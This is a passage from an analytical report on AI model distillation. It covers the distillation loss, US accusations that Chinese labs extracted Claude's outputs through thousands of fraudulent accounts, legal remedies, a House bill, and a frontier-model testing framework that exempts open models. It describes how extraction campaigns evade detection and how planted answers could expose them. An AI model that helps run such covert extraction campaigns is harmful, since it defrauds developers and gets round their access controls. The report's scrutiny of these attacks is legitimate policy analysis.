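5. The developer's computers adjust the student's weights slightly to reduce the loss, then repeat the process with more examples.

The classic loss, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, uses softened probabilities. If zᵢ is the teacher's score for token i, its softened probability is:

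pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is called the temperature. At T = 1 these are the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher T makes them more even, so that the student can see which wrong answers the teacher found nearly right. The student's softened probabilities, qᵢ, come from its own scores in the same way. The loss is then:

L = a × (−ln q(correct token), at T = 1) + (1 − a) × T² × Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

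The sum measures the mismatch between the two models and is zero when they agree exactly. The factor T² keeps the sum from losing influence as the temperature rises. The "correct token" term is useful when the developer already knows the right answer. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much that term counts.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and only three words can follow. The teacher scores them 4, 2 and 0, and the student scores them 2, 2 and 0.

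| Next word | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 86.7% | 66.5% | 42.2% |
| Sydney | 11.7% | 24.5% | 42.2% |
| Melbourne | 1.6% | 9.0% | 15.5% |

The mismatch at T = 2 is about 0.12. If training raises the student's score for Canberra from 2 to 3, the mismatch falls to about 0.03.

A customer of a closed model usually sees only the text, so a developer who distils one has to use a simpler loss:

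L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | the prompt and the answer so far)

Here yₜ is the token the teacher wrote at position t. If the teacher writes "Canberra", to which the student gave an ordinary probability of 46.8 per cent, the student's loss is 0.76. Raising the word's score to 3 increases its probability to 70.5 per cent and reduces the loss to 0.35. The student can't learn from this one answer that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne. It could learn this from many answers to the same prompt, because the teacher would sometimes write "Sydney", so a large volume of text partly makes up for the missing probabilities.

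Developers can also get more training data from each answer by asking the teacher model to include its reasoning, since the student model can learn to imitate every step. Anthropic says that DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished response, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts. Anthropic calls this distillation, but it is not imitation, and neither loss above describes it.

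### The accusations from February to September 2026

Google and OpenAI complained about distillation before Anthropic did. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks* reports that one campaign sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, and that OpenAI told Congress DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models. On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

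| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after | Anthropic's grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, censorship-safe answers on political subjects | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and timing that fitted its public product plans |

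Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and says the three companies bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. This makes an exact count difficult, although Anthropic says it has high confidence in who was responsible. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic did not publish the logs behind these claims, so outsiders have to rely on its description of them.

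The White House repeated the accusation in a memo of 23 April, signed by Michael Kratsios, who runs its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes the memo's claim that entities mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The White House promised to share information with American developers and to "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. Kratsios also doubted how much the copying achieved. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, he wrote that the resulting products could appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander".

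In June Anthropic made a larger accusation, this time against Alibaba. Anthropic's letter to two senators cited more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. He wrote on X that the company had built a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, notes that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this, and that Moonshot did not answer a request for comment before publication.

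Kratsios added that Moonshot had trained its models on GB300 servers, which contain some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and had obtained some of this computing power through Thailand. This is in some tension with the main charge, because the more computing power Moonshot had, the less distillation from Claude is needed to explain K3's quality.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies dated the distillation campaigns to at least late 2024 and thought the Chinese government probably knew about them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also listed which American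 models each company had targeted. They claimed, as quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

### How much training text could 16 million exchanges supply?

Anthropic did not say how long the exchanges were. A short answer might run to 500 tokens and a detailed one to 2,000, while a long coding session with written-out reasoning could reach 10,000. Assuming that every answer was usable, and ignoring the prompts, the three companies would have collected:

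| | 500 tokens per exchange | 2,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 75 million | 300 million | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | 1.7 billion | 6.8 billion | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 6.5 billion | 26 billion | 130 billion |

The estimate for all 16 million exchanges ranges from 8 billion to 160 billion tokens, with a middle estimate of 32 billion. In the September advisory, the agencies wrote of "billions of tokens" from "millions of requests", which suggests roughly a thousand tokens per request, so the true figure is probably nearer the low end.

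Developers now usually train large models on more than ten trillion tokens in the first and longest stage. The middle estimate is about 0.3 per cent of that, so nobody built a whole model out of these answers. The answers would matter much more in the later stages, when a developer turns a model that only continues text into one that writes good code or uses tools. A few billion tokens of Claude doing those things would be a very large training set for these stages, and Moonshot and MiniMax wanted these skills.

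The text was also cheap. Even at the $50 per million output tokens that Anthropic later charged for Fable, 32 billion tokens would cost $1.6 million. So if Anthropic lost a lot of money through these campaigns, most of the loss came from stronger competition.

The agencies' claim that distillation is at "the core" of Chinese strategy is hard to support from these quantities. CyberScoop reports that they inferred it from the scale of the campaigns. Just Security, which favours sanctions, had written after the April memo that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular developer. The agencies may have secret evidence, but the number of tokens alone does not show how much they contributed.

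### Did Moonshot distil Fable?

China's commerce ministry denied the American accusations. In a statement CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it said they "lack any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard because, it claimed, many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also cited large American companies that had called distillation a widely used technique, apparently referring to the July 2026 letter.

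The countercharge is true of some companies, but it doesn't establish a double standard. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use, and Thinking Machines used them, whereas Anthropic forbids the equivalent use of Claude and blocks Chinese customers.

The ministry's better argument was that very little time had passed between the releases of American and Chinese models. When Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, Fable had been publicly available for only about 15 days since its return after the Commerce Department's order. That is far too little time to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch, so Moonshot must have done most of the work on K3 without using Fable.

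But 15 days may be long enough to improve a model that is almost finished. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have gathered 9.6 million exchanges in 15 days, or about 19 billion tokens if each exchange averaged 2,000. MiniMax had already shown how quickly a company with a system in place could switch to a new model. Fable was also on sale for a period before 12 June, which the 15 days leave out. Moonshot could also have used what it had collected from older Claude models, although Kratsios named Fable.

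So the timing is strong evidence against K3 being a copy of Fable, but only weak evidence against Moonshot having used Fable to refine K3. OpenAI was more cautious than the White House. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had distilled GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

Several kinds of evidence could settle the question:

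- **Account records.** Anthropic could show its logs and payment data to an independent auditor, who could check whether Moonshot controlled the accounts and whether they used Fable or an older model.
- **Planted answers.** If Anthropic had given suspicious accounts unusual answers that appeared nowhere else, and K3 repeated them, Moonshot would find that very hard to explain. The September advisory says the Chinese companies tried to detect whether American developers had altered their models' behaviour, which suggests that they worried about something of this kind.
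- **K3's behaviour.** Anyone can test the published weights for habits that K3 shares with Fable. This is weaker evidence, because Claude's writing is all over the internet and a model can pick up its style there. Testers would need to find traits that Fable has and earlier Claude models lack.
- **Moonshot's training records.** Saved versions of K3 from before and after training on Claude's answers would show whether those answers made much difference. Only Moonshot can supply them, and it has little reason to unless they would clear it.

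Account records could prove that Moonshot broke Anthropic's rules without showing that doing so improved K3. That may be enough for a contract claim. Proving that K3's performance was stolen would require the training records, or something close to them.

### Three versions of the line

The letter's signatories, the White House and Anthropic agree about the easy cases.

| Case | The letter's signatories | White House | Anthropic |
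|---|---|---|---|
| A developer distils its own large model into a small one | Legitimate | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| A startup distils an open model whose licence allows it | Legitimate | Legitimate, as part of "open innovation" | Not mentioned, but within its general approval of the technique |
| A US startup openly pays for Claude and breaks the terms by training on its answers | Depends on whether "unlawful" includes breach of contract | Apparently normal on a small scale, unclear on an industrial one | Prohibited |
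| A foreign lab does the same on an industrial scale through fake accounts | A legitimate concern | Theft | Illicit |

Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation plays a "vital role" in AI, but objected to distillation that is large-scale, covert and "aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology". As Axios interprets it, the administration treats small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, and industrial-scale distillation as theft if it involves fake accounts, evasive ways of getting access or violations of American companies' terms. A startup that broke those terms on an industrial scale under its own name would be committing theft by Axios's description, but Kratsios objected only to covert distillation.

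The agreement explains how Google and OpenAI could sign the letter five months after complaining about distillation themselves. Amodei also accepted the letter's call for targeted measures against unlawful copying. The disagreement is over what should happen next. The signatories warn against "sweeping restrictions". Anthropic wants industry and government to coordinate a response, and says the distillation campaigns are another reason for chip controls, because extracting and using so much text takes advanced chips. The White House was considering sanctions.

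Anthropic also argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is probably right, since a developer that wants Claude's coding ability has no need to collect examples of its refusals. But users can remove refusals from any open-weight model, however its developer trained it, so this safety argument is really about who gets powerful models.

### What the law offers

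A closed lab's simplest claim is breach of contract, because its terms forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs. It can also close the accounts of customers who do this without going to court. A lawsuit is much harder, because a Chinese developer that bought access from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms, and an American judgment against it would be difficult to enforce in China.

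Trade-secret law allows people to learn how a product works by studying it, known as reverse engineering, but not to obtain a secret by misrepresentation. Fake accounts would therefore strengthen a developer's claim. Anthropic would still have to show that Claude's answers, which it sells to anyone who pays, gave away a secret. According to an analysis on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), it is hard to prove a link between particular outputs and a competitor's abilities, and prosecutors could use the main US computer-fraud law but would struggle to reach people overseas.

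Copyright is even less promising. American law requires a human author, so an answer that Claude wrote by itself probably has no copyright. Even if it did, copyright would not protect a skill such as debugging code.

Export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale either, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune in June. The government can, however, put a company on the Entity List or freeze its assets without first winning a lawsuit. According to Just Security, officials build such cases on undisclosed evidence, often including classified intelligence. Sanctions are therefore the most usable remedy against a foreign lab, but they also give the public the least opportunity to check the accusation.

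### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April, would make the process more public. The State Department would have 180 days to identify who had carried out "model extraction attacks" on American closed models, and would publish their names on a website. A committee of officials would then vote on adding offenders to the Entity List, and the president could choose to freeze their assets. In the bill as introduced, the vote covers only attacks after the initial assessment, so the campaigns of early 2026 would not trigger one.

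The broad definition covers unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model, if the person doing it gets round access controls, uses false credentials or simply violates terms that prohibit training on outputs. There is no minimum scale. Officials could infer the purpose from features of the requests, such as their volume, their focus on particular skills and how well they fit the timetable of another model's development.

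The debate is about China and Russia, but the text as introduced also counts any foreign person who carries out such an attack as an "entity of concern." A Canadian startup or a British university that trained a small model on Claude's answers could therefore qualify, while an American company that did the same could not.

Critics have objected to basing federal sanctions on private terms of service, which differ between companies and can change at any time. The Taiwanese news service SUN Media (2026) reports proposals to limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, to protect safety research and open-source development explicitly, and to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. These changes would bring the bill close to the line that Kratsios and the letter's signatories both drew. The bill as introduced does not require such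 a summary, and it forbids the State Department to publish confidential information from the AI companies without their permission. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill before approving it, so some of these details may have changed.

Just Security defends the bill as a way to build a public record in a debate that has depended on disclosures by the targeted companies. It calls for officials to report how much distillation contributed to each lab's models. It also acknowledges the burden on American cloud providers and the hard questions that asset freezes would raise for companies whose products run on Chinese open-weight models.

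The committee voted 43 to 0, according to the legislative tracker The Lobby (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) dates the vote to 22 April and estimates that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million through 2031. Huxiu wrote in July that the House had passed the bill, but it seems to have confused the House with its committee, since SUN Media still described only a committee vote at the end of that month. The bill had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged the government to pass it. Just Security had suggested that Congress might attach the bill to the annual defence bill.

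A milder proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed in October. It would have the federal standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between open models. One sponsor, Representative Pat Harrigan, said that by copying American developers, foreign ones could stay 6 to 12 months behind them for "5 to 10% of the spend". The article gives no source for that figure, and a developer that distils still has to pay for most of its own training.

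### Are AI developers in a position to complain?

American AI companies trained their own models largely on other people's writing from the internet. Johnson reports that authors, artists and media organisations are suing them for doing so without permission or payment. In February, The Decoder wrote "yes, you read that right" to point out the irony of Google and OpenAI complaining of data theft.

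The critics have a strong point on copyright. AI developers generally argue that training on a book is fair use, because the model learns from the book without replacing it. If that defence works for a novel, it should work at least as well for an answer from Claude, which probably has no copyright to infringe. Some other differences between distillation and training on books are also smaller than they look. Anthropic can say its terms forbid this use, but many websites have terms too, and authors also complain that AI models compete with them.

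The fake accounts are a more important difference. A company crawling a public website does not usually have to pose as thousands of separate customers or get around a ban on its whole country.

The criticism also has little bearing on national security. If distillation gives the Chinese military a better model, the US government has a reason to prevent it, whatever Anthropic did with other people's books. The criticism matters more when companies ask the government to enforce a ban on training with their models' outputs. A law that punished only account fraud would let the government act against the campaigns Anthropic described. It would not give AI companies the kind of control over their output that they are fighting in court to deny to authors.

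## Did the letter change US policy on open models?

The letter probably didn't change US policy much. Eleven days after it appeared, White House officials told AI companies that a new scheme for testing frontier models would leave out open-weight ones. The New York Times also reported that the administration had backed away from sanctioning Chinese developers after the industry objected. The letter was the public part of a lobbying campaign that probably influenced both decisions. But the administration already favoured open weights before 24 July, and for months it had held off blacklisting Chinese companies to avoid upsetting Beijing. By early December it had apparently neither sanctioned Moonshot nor put the company on the Entity List.

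### The reported retreat

The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises the fullest account, a New York Times report. For several weeks that summer, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles debated whether to intervene much more aggressively in the market for open models. Five of the newspaper's sources said the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. The officials also discussed limiting federal agencies' choice of models and issuing new Commerce Department rules. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, they turned to making American models more competitive instead.

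The Times spoke to more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials. They are well placed to know which options the administration discussed, but less reliable about why it dropped them. Industry officials have a reason to credit their own campaign, and a White House official would probably rather say the administration listened to American companies than to Beijing.

Another Times report suggests that the letter did not immediately end the discussion. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the White House was preparing to restrict particular Chinese models, which it preferred to a blanket ban. The article dates from 25 July at the earliest, because it mentions that OpenAI and Google had already signed the letter. The letter's wording did not rule out such a targeted ban.

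According to the same Times report, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. In the week of the letter, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Axios that he had not been involved in any conversation with the administration about banning those models. Both accounts could be true if Brockman's colleagues did the lobbying, or if the lobbying was for something short of a ban.

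The new emphasis on American competitiveness is hard to find in the administration's next major technology document. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a 24-page White House national security strategy published in August names 15 critical technology areas, with 12 subfields under AI, but mentions neither open weights nor open-source software. The strategy describes its lists as incomplete, and the White House science office was still due to publish a separate AI plan, so the omission doesn't prove indifference. But the strategy gave no sign that the letter's signatories would get the computing power and shared training resources they had asked for.

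### What does the August framework cover?

President Trump's order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. Under the text in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of a classified test of cyber capabilities.
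2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who use their early access to make critical infrastructure more secure.

Under the order, government testers could start work on a model 30 days before its developer gives it to organizations such as banks and power companies, but they have no power to delay it if they find problems. An earlier draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

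The order also bars officials from using this part of it to require a licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. This limits only what they can do under that part, so any protection it gives open weights is narrow. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to take two of Anthropic's models off the market.

The order does not distinguish open models from closed ones. Officials made that distinction in the framework, which a White House official said was complete by the deadline of 1 August, 60 days after 2 June, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies at the White House, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its contents the same day. A covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security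 risks. The framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. Three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials at the same meeting said they were considering adding open models later. The promise also covers only models that are already public, so new ones could still be tested before publication, when tests of open weights are most useful.

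The exemption's effect depends on how officials define "state-of-the-art", and that definition is not public. Open models were still six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If officials fixed the threshold at the level of the best closed models of July 2026, an open model would probably reach it in early 2027, and the exemption would then spare its developer a review. If the threshold instead rises with the best models, an open model that stays behind would never reach it, and the exemption would change nothing.

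The White House does not plan to publish the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that even much of the industry did not know the thresholds, the models included or the list of trusted partners. Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said there may be good reasons to classify the test, but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

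Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that even the companies involved were relying on memory of what the White House had presented to them. The framework also had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, such as the one an unreleased OpenAI model caused at Hugging Face. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described it as a de facto licensing system. If closed developers cannot in practice refuse to take part, the exemption is worth considerably more to open developers.

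### Does the exemption favour Chinese developers?

Many of the best open models are Chinese, so critics soon complained that the administration had helped the wrong companies. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, thought the exemption might help Chinese developers of open models, "which is probably not what [administration officials] want".

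They have a point about American closed models. If government testing delayed a closed model by the full 30 days, the developer would lose a quarter of a four-month lead over open models, or a seventh of a seven-month lead. But a developer can give the government access while still running its own tests, so the real delay may be much shorter.

Including open models would not have closed this gap. The framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", one of Axios' sources said, and "China doesn't care about that". Moonshot would have ignored the invitation. Nvidia or Reflection AI might have felt obliged to accept it, which would have put American open-model developers at a disadvantage against Moonshot too. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for K3 or Qwen, and that officials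 were still negotiating separately over restrictions on the use of Chinese models.

The exemption's more serious drawback is for defenders. For a closed model, the framework gives banks and power companies a chance to find flaws before criminals can use the same capability. The government doesn't help American developers of open weights arrange this, though they can give defenders a head start themselves, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. The exemption doesn't prevent government testing, since British and American testers had already assessed K3 without any framework.

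### Should every model face the same tests?

Two groups pressed the administration from opposite sides in the last week of July. Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, which promotes open models for cyber defence, launched on the 27th and later grew to more than 230 members, according to The Decoder. The next day, employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for ways to slow AI development in an emergency.

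The petition did not ask for limits on open weights, but open weights complicate its demand. A government or a group of companies could halt the next training run whether or not the developer meant to publish the result, but could do nothing about copies people had already downloaded. Anyone who wants the ability to halt training therefore has a reason to want open models tested before publication. The June order offers the petitioners little, because it sets up tests for cyber capabilities and not for loss of control. The petition is unlikely to have affected the framework, which was due only four days later.

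Two proposals from August would end the exemption by testing open and closed models alike, but they differ sharply on how to treat Chinese developers. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes admitting any model to the American market if it passes tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators could withdraw a model if later tests revealed a new flaw. China already screens models offered to its public, including foreign ones, though for political content, so it would find it hard to object in principle. Claims that a Chinese company had stolen an American model's abilities would go to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports.

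The article supports its claim of a consensus on testing by quoting the phrase "proportionate safeguards" from an industry letter. The phrase seems to come from the startups' separate letter, not from *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, whose signatories took no position on compulsory testing.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, proposes starting with tests and published results and ending with restrictions. A regular testing programme would cost about $60 million a year. The federal standards agency NIST would write voluntary standards, and cloud companies and government buyers would gradually require them in their contracts. The Commerce Department could then use the test results to bar American companies from hosting particular models, as it barred the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024.

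The two proposals differ most over what counts as a danger. The former official would test a model for "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary" as well as security flaws, and doubts that any existing Chinese model would come close to passing. *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls it protectionism to treat Chinese open models as too risky and American ones as safe.

Political training can affect a model's ordinary work, even though its view of the Tiananmen Square massacre hardly matters to a hospital that wants summaries of patient notes. The former official cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Testers could measure that danger directly by giving the model such prompts and checking its code, without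 grading its politics. Beijing would find such a standard harder to dismiss, and an American model with the same fault would also fail it.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for makers of business software, opposes regulating models by how developers release them. In *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem*, the group's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, asks governments to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release". She also wants federal buyers to stay neutral between open and closed models, and officials to publish guidance on checking where an open model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. Her proposals are more practical than the July 2026 letter's. Tying responsibility to conduct works well for a hospital or bank that regulators can find and inspect, but badly for an anonymous attacker with a downloaded model.

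*Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that on 2 December the group was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. It evidently did not think the August exemption had settled the issue.

### Chips instead of models

In November the administration restricted Chinese AI developers' computing power through a Commerce Department rule on chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule does not stop Americans from downloading or hosting Chinese models.

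The administration was divided over the rule. Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman (2026) report in *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* that the Commerce Department published it "by and at" the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said this unusual wording suggested that someone had dragged Commerce "kicking and screaming over the finish line". Lutnick had resisted earlier chip restrictions because he expected them to start a trade war, while Bessent had publicly criticised Lutnick's department for being too soft. Within hours of the order to act, President Trump said that he understood "both sides" and warned of a possible "blow-up with China".

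On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one was Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, and that most of the others belonged to the group around Megaspeed, a company at the centre of a scandal over Nvidia chips. Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in June 2024, and Megaspeed's chip imports began within a week. A person close to Alibaba described the payment as a deposit on rented computing. Alibaba said Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips and promised to fight the listing.

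The department said it acted because these companies might divert chips to unauthorised users. It did not cite Alibaba's Qwen models or Anthropic's accusation that Alibaba had distilled Claude. American startups could use Qwen as before.

Moonshot was not among the seven. The government had accused it of distillation in July and named it in a joint advisory in September, but the chip rule may hurt it more than either. The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to rented chips abroad. That would delay K3's successor for the American companies that rely on Moonshot's models, even though no American rule stops them from using these.

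Beijing might also limit the supply. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, so K3 would stay available. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports, and the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. But a future model might still need Beijing's permission before its developer could publish the weights, and American officials would have no say in the decision.

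### Why did the administration hold back?

Some of what the signatories wanted was already American policy. The 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged open weights, and on 22 July Michael Kratsios of the White House science office praised the "open innovation ecosystem" in a series of posts that also accused Moonshot of theft. A week earlier, before K3 appeared, national cyber director Sean Cairncross told reporters that the administration could not succeed "without securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem", according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). He may have meant open-source software in general, since he was discussing a programme to scan for security flaws. The same day, an unnamed official did not rule out further action on Chinese open models.

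The letter could therefore have made the most difference to the measures against Chinese models. Its long list of signatories showed officials that many companies besides Nvidia cared about open weights. But the letter never mentions China, so anyone who wanted to tell officials that a ban on Chinese models would be a mistake had to do so separately.

In private, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta developed a common argument through messages, phone calls and video conferences, because they feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would win over the White House, according to The Decoder's summary. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was their most effective advocate. On 23 July, Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reported that he had unusual influence with the administration and had called Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick, the three officials leading the debate, "incredible people".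 He met Bessent, Lutnick and Trump the following week, according to Mitchell. Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026) reports that he also discussed open models with Senator Mark Warner.

A private meeting with the president probably had more influence than any signature. But their effects are hard to separate, because Huang helped publicise the letter and could point to its signatories to show that he was not speaking only for Nvidia.

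David Sacks, the former White House adviser, had attacked the closed labs a week before the letter. Axios quotes him as writing that they had "laid their cards on the table" and calling on the rest of Silicon Valley to respond. Chan's remark about fear of an oligopoly suggests that some people in the administration shared Sacks's view. The framework fits that view well, since its request to submit models covers the leading closed labs but not their open competitors. But Sacks had no formal power over sanctions, and Axios reported that week that officials focused on national security were gaining influence. His arguments may have shaped the exemption for open models without deciding what happened to Moonshot.

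Trade diplomacy explains the lack of blacklisting better than anything the industry did in July. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, found that the Commerce Department added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none between October 2025 and 26 June 2026. At the old pace, it would have added names about seven times. The pause followed a summit in Busan at which Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, calmed their trade war.

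Officials had also held back in a very similar case. In June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but the administration waited to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* attributes the story to Reuters. The delay came a month before K3 and the letter, so neither can have caused it. In the summer, industry officials told the Times they expected no hard measures before Xi's visit, planned for September.

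But diplomacy cannot explain everything. The August exemption also covers American open models, which have no bearing on relations with Beijing. And the administration imposed the November chip rule as Trump was leaving for talks in China, so it did not always put good relations first.

Doubts about enforcement probably ruled out a ban on downloads, especially after Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which favours other restrictions, calls a rushed ban "bound to fail". But officials were also considering a ban on cloud companies' dealings with Chinese developers, which they could have enforced against a few large American firms. If they dropped that too, they must have had another reason. The British and American finding that K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking may have made action seem less urgent.

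The decisions therefore seem to have had different causes. Diplomacy is the most likely reason the administration left Moonshot off the Entity List. The administration's existing support for open models and the campaign against the closed labs more plausibly explain the exemption. The letter is most likely to have mattered in the decision on the cloud ban, which would have taken business from Microsoft, the letter's organiser. But Microsoft's private objections may have been enough on their own.

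Huang's removal from Nvidia that autumn is weak evidence of how much his lobbying had mattered. The administration tightened chip controls around the same time, perhaps because he had lost his influence, but the scandal that led to his removal concerned Chinese access to Nvidia's chips and was itself a reason for tighter controls. No new restriction on Chinese open models seems to have followed.

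Better evidence may exist in government files:

| Evidence | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Drafts of the framework from before 24 July | If they already exempted open models, the letter did not cause the exemption |
| Officials' notes of meetings with executives in late July | Which objections changed their minds, and whether anyone mentioned the letter |
| Records of the panel that approves Entity List additions | Whether it considered Moonshot, and who stopped a listing |
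| Legal advice on a cloud ban | Whether officials thought the ban unworkable before companies complained |
| Policy in a period with no summit planned | If sanctions on Moonshot followed, diplomacy had probably been holding them back |

The drafts would be the most useful, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on at least one of them before the deadline. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed a freedom of information request for the framework. The final text alone would not show whether officials added the exemption in the eight days between the letter and the deadline.
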